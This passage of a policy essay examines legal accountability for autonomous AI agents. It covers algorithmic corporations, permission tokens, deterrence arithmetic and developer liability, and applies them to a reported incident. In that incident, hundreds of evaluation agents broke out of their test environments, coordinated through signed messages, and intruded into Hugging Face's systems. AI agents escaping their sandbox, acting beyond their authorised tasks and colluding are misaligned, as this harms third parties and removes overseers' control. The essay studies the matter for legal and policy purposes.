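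### The algorithmic corporation

Their solution is a new legal entity called an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. AI systems would run it, and its human owners would have to disclose their ownership. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name, and it would stay the same entity even after every program in it had been replaced.

Each A-corp would have a secret digital key, which the owner would give to an AI manager. The manager could issue limited permissions, called tokens, to other programs. For example, one program might be allowed to inspect network settings but not change them, and another might be allowed to spend up to 100 dollars. Anyone dealing with the A-corp could check the token without asking whether today's program was the same as yesterday's. Any act under a valid token would count as the A-corp's own, and people could use a record of the tokens to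 trace it to the manager and the owner.

This would solve thin identification fairly directly. The owners could lose what they had invested, and courts could also take their other assets if they had used the A-corp for fraud or underfunded it. Owners who had ordered the harm or negligently caused it would be liable in the usual way.

Arbel and colleagues' approach to thick identification relies on AI agents needing money and computing power to achieve anything. If a manager gave broad permissions to a program with different goals, the program might spend everything on those goals, so the manager would share control only with programs it trusted and give the rest narrow tasks. Even an exact copy would not always be safe. A manager that wants users to be helped could share its key with a copy, but one that wants to do the helping itself might find the copy a rival. A-corps that chose badly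 would run out of money and disappear. The survivors would tend to act as coherent agents and avoid harms for which a court might take their assets.

### Applying the scheme to the intrusion

Arbel and colleagues do not discuss the attack on Hugging Face, but their scheme might have dealt with it as follows. Suppose OpenAI had placed all the ExploitGym agents in one A-corp and given each a token for its own target program. No agent would have had the authority to enter Hugging Face's systems or assign work to another agent. On 13 July, some agents began signing their messages after one had accidentally impersonated another. At least 19 of them posted keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. A token from the A-corp could have shown both that two messages came from the same sender and that the sender had the right to give orders, whereas a signature could show only the first.

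The tokens would have helped Hugging Face only if the intruders had presented them. Under the proposal, an act legally counts as an A-corp's only if the A-corp's certificate accompanies it. An intruder has good reason to leave its certificate out or use a stolen one. Arbel and colleagues suggest that the law may eventually have to require an A-corp for every capable AI agent. Even then, somebody would still have to solve the thin problem of connecting unsigned acts to the right A-corp.

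It is also unclear how many A-corps the agents should have had. Suppose the attack is worth 1 unit of computing power to each of 700 agents, and each agent has its own A-corp with 10 units. A court has an even chance of identifying the agent that breaks in, and would then take everything it has. An agent that cares only about itself would gain 1 unit and expect to lose 5, so it would not attack. An agent that cares equally about all 700 would attack, because it would count a gain of 700 against the same expected loss of 5. To deter it, the court would have to treat the 700 agents as one and be able to take all 7,000 units, which would raise the expected loss to 3,500.

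The real agents seem to have been somewhere between these cases, since most helped the others but some put their own task first. Many were near the end of their budgets. An agent with only 1 unit left has an expected loss of 0.5, so it would go ahead even for its own sake. An A-corp that outlasted its agents could still lose property, but this would deter them only if they cared about what happened to the A-corp after they stopped.

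The scheme's limited permissions would suit a system spread over several worlds, though an outpost could keep using a revoked token until news of the revocation reached it. Tokens that expired automatically, as leases do, would limit the damage.

### Objections to the proposal

Some lawyers doubt that the law needs the concept of an AI agent. Jack Balkin wrote in 2015 that the question is how to divide rights and duties among the people involved, and Ryan Calo argued that little is gained by pretending robots have intentions. Maarten Herbosch argued in 2025 that AI agents still need people so often that there is less reason to treat them as legal persons. Arbel and colleagues reply that his observation already looks dated. They claim only that AI agents respond to costs and benefits, not that they are conscious. The July agents ran for days without human guidance. This supports the reply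 to Herbosch but doesn't refute Balkin, because people can be responsible for a system that nobody is guiding.

Lynn LoPucki favoured banning businesses run by algorithms because he expected them to be useful mainly for crime. Arbel and colleagues think A-corps would help prevent crime because their owners would be disclosed and their acts traceable. Whether they are right depends largely on enforcement. An A-corp whose harms go undetected keeps its money, so competition would reward both concealment and good behaviour. Competition would also be too slow to stop an A-corp that could do enormous damage before it failed.

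### Holding the developer liable

The alternative is to make developers or operators pay. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI was both, and it also controlled the computers on which the agents ran. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it and said that it had told the police. Thin identification came five days later, when OpenAI came forward. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm. Intent matters for many crimes, but a company can be negligent without meaning any harm.

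OpenAI had some opportunity to prevent the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 4 July, heavy activity by agents caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, paused several evaluations and cleared away the earlier messages, then approved a restart on 7 July. The new board appeared the next day. A court considering negligence would ask whether a careful developer would have resumed so soon, and it could answer that without deciding whether there had been one AI or 700.

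Gabriel Weil has proposed going further by making developers liable for harm from dangerous AI systems even if they took reasonable care, and by adding punitive damages when a small harm showed that a much larger one had been possible. This would give developers a reason to spend money on prevention before a disaster too large for any company to pay for. The rule would be easy to apply to OpenAI here, but harder to apply in the story of the household's internet connection, where several companies' models contributed and one model came from an unknown source. It would not help much if the developer had gone out of business.

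*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, takes a more flexible position. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately to solve particular problems. An AI system could then be answerable for damage without having a right to vote or to go on running. One of the paper's models is maritime law, under which a court can seize a ship to pay for harm it has done, even if nobody can find the owner. This wasn't necessary in July, because OpenAI came forward. But if the owner of a Mars outpost went bankrupt while the outpost kept working, a court could order the seizure of its drills and power supply, and someone on Mars would have to carry out the order.
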